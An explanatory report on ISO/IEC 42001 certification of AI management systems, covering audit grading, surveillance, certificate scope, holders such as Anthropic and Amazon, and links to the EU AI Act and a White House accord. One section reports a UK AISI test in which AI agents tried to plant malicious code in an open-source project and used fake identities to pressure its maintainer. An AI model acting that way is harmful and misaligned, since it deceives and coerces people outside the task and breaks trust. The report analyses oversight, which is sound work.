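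If a nonconformity is minor, the certifier can grant a certificate once it has accepted a plan for correcting it. If it is major, the certifier must first verify that the correction works, and must repeat stage 2 if it can't do so within six months of the end of that stage. An auditor who wants to please the client could therefore help by grading a major nonconformity as minor. Recording it as an "opportunity for improvement" would help the client even more, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids this.

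People who did not take part in the audit make the certification decision. Whoever reviews the audit report must meet nearly the same requirements for AI knowledge and experience as the auditors, but the person who signs off can have less of both if someone else has done the review. Reviewers can catch weak reasoning or a grade that does not fit the evidence, but they can't easily catch something the auditors never looked at. They also work for the same certifier as the auditors, and it depends on the client's fee.

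The certificate must include a statement that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so Calder may not put the certification mark on its loan app.

A certificate also does not mean that Calder obeys the law. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditors must know the legal obligations that apply to AI, and they assess whether the management system can keep Calder within them. They might check that someone at Calder tracks discrimination law and tests the model against it, but they do not rule on whether the model discriminates unlawfully.

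### Surveillance and recertification

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier must do a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year except the year of recertification, and the first must come within 12 months of the certification decision. LRQA normally visits every six months. Each year's surveillance should take about a third as long as the initial audit, or two and a half days for Calder.

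These shorter audits always cover internal audits, management reviews, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes to the system, but only a sample of the controls. For high-risk or sensitive AI, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier and the client to agree on extra surveillance, which can include indicators that would prompt another check. Calder's indicators might be a new version of the scoring model, or a gap above its limit for two quarters in a row. The client supplies the indicators, so the arrangement depends on the client reporting them honestly.

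Calder must also tell its certifier without delay about major changes to its management system, ownership or key staff. The certifier can visit at short notice or unannounced to follow up complaints or changes. It must suspend the certificate if Calder refuses surveillance or if the management system fails seriously or persistently. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the failure is confined to one part of the business, the certifier removes that part from the certificate's scope and the rest stays certified. A company can therefore keep its certificate after failing with one of its AI systems, and an outsider would notice only by comparing the old scope with the new one.

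In the third year, before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole system again and reviews how it performed over the cycle. This should take at least two-thirds of the time a first audit of the same organisation would need, or five days for Calder if nothing has changed. Stage 1 is necessary only after significant changes. Calder has to correct any major nonconformity before the expiry date, or the certificate lapses. If it lapses, Calder has six months to finish the outstanding work before the certifier must repeat at least stage 2.

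## Who holds certificates, and what one shows about a frontier AI developer

Counts of certificates usually come from the ISO Survey, which first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, the survey counts only certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025 and came from certifiers accredited by a signatory to the global recognition arrangement. So it leaves out the unaccredited certificates that several certifiers issued while they waited for accreditation.

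The survey found more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers. About 2.95 million of these are for quality, environmental management, and health and safety. That leaves roughly 330,000 for all other standards, including information security, so the number for AI must be lower than that, and is probably much lower. This upper limit is too loose to show which countries or sectors lead. The market seems young, though. In January 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced only the second ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from its Japanese branch.

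IAF CertSearch, an online database of accredited certificates, is useful for looking up a single company but less useful for counting certificates. International rules have required certifiers to use it since October 2024. The German accreditation body, DAkkS, says in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not enforce this requirement, and warns that uploading data voluntarily may break accreditation law. Counts from the database are therefore likely to be too low for Germany.

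The number of certificates also does not measure how much AI they cover. The Japanese certificate went to Uniadex, an IT company, for a single internal chat application. It would count the same as a certificate for a cloud provider's main AI services.

### Why companies want a certificate

Business customers want evidence that a supplier manages its AI responsibly, but few can audit the supplier themselves. A certificate is evidence that the supplier can show to many customers. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) makes this argument in a 2026 article that calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark". A spokesman for Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing risk while laws lagged behind.

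Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows certificates to its customers and asks its suppliers for them. Vendors that store or host its data must undergo independent security audits and hold "recognized certifications", according to Anthropic's summary of its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026. The summary does not name ISO/IEC 42001 among them. Such contract terms spread certification through a supply chain, because a vendor that wants the contract must get certified even if it sees no other benefit.

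Consultancies have a further motive. KPMG Canada (2026) said it sought certification partly to gain experience it could share with clients who face the same questions from boards and regulators. In its *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026), Schellman, which certified Anthropic, reported a surge of interest. Both firms sell services related to the standard, so their accounts are better evidence of how they market it than of how many buyers require it.

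### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. ANAB had accredited Schellman less than four months earlier. The initial audit took place while ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out how much auditors must know about AI, was still a draft.

Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation" of its framework for identifying and reducing risks. It listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the framework's main elements and hoped the certificate would reassure the public about its commitment to AI safety. An auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 can confirm that a company has a testing procedure and follows it, but the standard has no measure of whether the tests are hard enough to expose a dangerous model.

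Anthropic's public statements do not make clear exactly what the certificate covers. The announcement refers to "our AI management system" without listing products, teams or sites, and directs readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the service through which developers use its models, and has a separate page for consumer products. The certificate might cover only commercial products, or Anthropic might list it there because business customers are the ones who ask about it.

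The scope of a certificate matters for a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. If the scope covers only the commercial service, auditors have less reason to examine how researchers train a new model or use it inside the company. The rule that a scope must include all significant processes should bring in at least some of the training, but how much depends on the wording of the scope and on what the certifier accepts.

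The help page still listed the certificate in November 2026. If Schellman issued it around the time of the announcement, it should expire in about January 2028, and the first surveillance audit should have taken place by early 2026. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry created or renewed on 21 October 2025. Anthropic joined the registry that day, so the date is probably unrelated to an audit. The entry doesn't give a scope or an expiry date.

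A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, gives the dates of issue and expiry and cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025. A customer could use that version number to request the correct statement.

### Other developers

Several large technology companies hold certificates for particular products:

- **Amazon.** The certificate for its cloud business covers four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. AWS reported that its surveillance audit in November 2025 had no findings.
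- **Microsoft.** The certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.
- **IBM.** IBM has an accredited certificate for its Granite language models, which are openly available but are not among the most capable.
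- **Google.** CEPA reports that Google has certified parts of its AI operations.

Amazon's and Microsoft's certificates cover the services through which customers access a model. Microsoft's auditors could examine how Microsoft chooses, offers and monitors an OpenAI model, but they had no mandate to examine how OpenAI trained it.

Sources conflict on whether OpenAI is certified. CEPA counts it as certified, and StackPosture's *OpenAI*, a third-party compliance tracker, recorded ISO/IEC 42001 on the company's trust portal in June 2026. A November copy of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards on security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table from 28 July, doesn't list it either. The table is weak evidence because it also leaves out two of the standards that the portal names. The portal is better evidence because a company normally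 advertises its certificates there.

CEPA may have meant Microsoft's certificate, which covers OpenAI models. CEPA also dates BSI's British accreditation to January 2026, two months after BSI announced it, so its details warrant some caution. OpenAI probably has no current certificate, but a customer can ask OpenAI for the document to check.

### Questions about frontier models

People who worry about the most capable AI models tend to ask whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users or developers, and whether a thief could copy its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and run it without any safeguards. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with such questions only through general duties to assess risks, choose controls and check that those controls work. Anthropic's summary of its commitments describes more specific rules, which the company wrote for itself.

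| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | Anthropic's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have dangerous capabilities? | Process only: the company assesses the risks it identifies | Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, for example for chemical and biological weapons |
| Does it deceive people? | No specific requirement, only the general process | Testers look for deception, and one threshold concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
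| Are the weights secure? | Process only, with no required level of protection | A published framework on protecting weights, and access controls that need two people |
| Is training and internal use before release safe? | Process only, for activities in scope | Regular risk reports on whether to continue development |
| Should the company release the model? | Process only: the company sets its own release criteria | Tests before release, and risk reports on whether to continue deployment |

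ISO/IEC 42001 sets no threshold on any of the five. Suppose one developer will not release a model that gives a novice any real help with a pathogen, while another will release such a model if it refuses most requests for that help. Both could be certified, but each would need a documented risk assessment, a person responsible for the decision, and records showing that it had followed its own rule.

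A certificate could still provide an outside check on promises that are otherwise voluntary. If Anthropic made its capability thresholds part of the certified management system, Schellman's auditors could check whether it had run the required tests and applied the required safeguards. However, the company decides which of its policies the system contains, subject to the certifier's view of the scope, and it can change them. Anthropic revised its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. After a change like this, auditors check the company against the new version, even if the old one was stricter.

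The auditors would also need unusual expertise. A team that meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006 may understand machine learning and bias well but know nothing about virology. It could confirm that Anthropic tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but would struggle to judge whether the test questions were the right ones. ISO/IEC 42006 does not specifically require the certifier to bring in an expert on biological weapons.

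Anthropic does much of its risk assessment outside certification. Its summary lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the non-profit METR as outside testers of its models. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, which independent outsiders may review. The certificate is last in the company's list of nine ways it assesses risk.

### An attack during a test

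The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a serious incident in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code.

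AISI's set-up was partly at fault. Cyber Daily reported that some tasks had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers also hadn't realised that models trained to behave well might still need an explicit instruction not to manipulate people. AISI still called the behaviour potentially deceptive and more severe than it had anticipated.

The incident does not show that Anthropic's certification auditors missed anything. They audit a management system and have no duty to run a model in a simulated attack. A model can also behave badly without any nonconformity in that system. If Anthropic's procedures required a social engineering test before release and nobody ran it, that would be a nonconformity. If they required no such test, an auditor would have to show that the risk assessment was inadequate, which is harder.

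ISO/IEC 42001 would still require a certified developer to act on what it had learned. The company should reconsider its assessments of risk and of effects on people, including those who never chose to use its product, such as the maintainer. If it finds a nonconformity, it must correct it, look for the cause and check whether the same failure could occur elsewhere. Annex A's controls also include a plan for telling users about incidents.

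At the next surveillance audit, an auditor could ask who received AISI's report, which entry in the risk register changed, and who decided that the model should stay available. The certifier's strongest sanction is to suspend or withdraw the certificate, and it cannot order the company to withdraw the model.

An auditor would have most trouble finding the cause. A developer could blame the impossible tasks, correct its advice to testers and leave its models' training unchanged. AISI's account of its own mistakes would support that explanation, but the training may also be a cause. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to review whether its correction worked, but has no method for separating the two causes.

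### Is a management audit enough?

The case for certifying a frontier AI developer is that certification addresses ordinary organisational failures. Someone may report a warning that no one is responsible for handling, or a team may skip a test because a release is late. Under a management system, named people are responsible for these tasks and keep records, which the certifier reviews every year. A single evaluation of one model provides neither this assigned responsibility nor the yearly review. The company must also consider harm to outsiders as part of the impact assessment.

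Certification can also be part of a stricter scheme. According to ISO, product certification schemes can incorporate ISO/IEC 42006. A regulator or a group of large customers could, for example, require both an audited management system and a set of tests that each model has to pass. The tests would supply the thresholds that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks.

In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing a company's governance is not enough on its own. They propose also auditing the model before release and the applications built on it. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is mostly a governance audit. A company with excellent procedures can still train a model that behaves in ways its staff did not foresee, and only tests of the model would reveal that behaviour.

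Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss problems. They want auditors to be able to examine a model's internal workings, as well as documents about how the developer built and tested it. A certification auditor sees many such documents but may never use the model or see its source code or raw data.

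These objections are strongest against the view that a certificate proves a model is safe. They apply much less to the claim that certification improves a company's habits, although the evidence for that claim is also weak. The Canadian pilot covered one financial institution, so its result provides little evidence about a company that trains frontier models.

### The EU AI Act and the White House Accord

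An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the European Union's AI Act. In July 2026 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC published a separate standard for the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the act. CEPA describes the two standards as overlapping but not interchangeable, and expects many companies to adopt both. The cost will burden small vendors most, but they have some time because the EU has postponed some of its most demanding high-risk obligations until 2027 and 2028.

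The act does not generally require an accredited auditor either. For most high-risk uses in its Annex III, the provider checks its own quality management system. If Calder Finance, the invented lender, operated in the EU, its credit-scoring model would fall into this group.

Another part of the act covers frontier models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are closer to the questions in the table above than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, and Article 55 does not require a management system certificate.

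In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Each promised to set up its own team and appoint an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, including controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". AISI's incident involved a similar danger of unexpected access.

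Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the companies have a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing an audit. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor accreditation appears in the published deadlines, so it is unclear what qualifications the auditor needs or whether an existing certificate would count. Taken literally, monitoring model safety is a different job from auditing a management system once a year.

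Anthropic could ask Schellman to do both the certification and the monitoring, but the ban on certifiers doing their clients' internal audits might prevent it. If the monitoring became part of Anthropic's internal checks, Anthropic would need a different firm for one of them.
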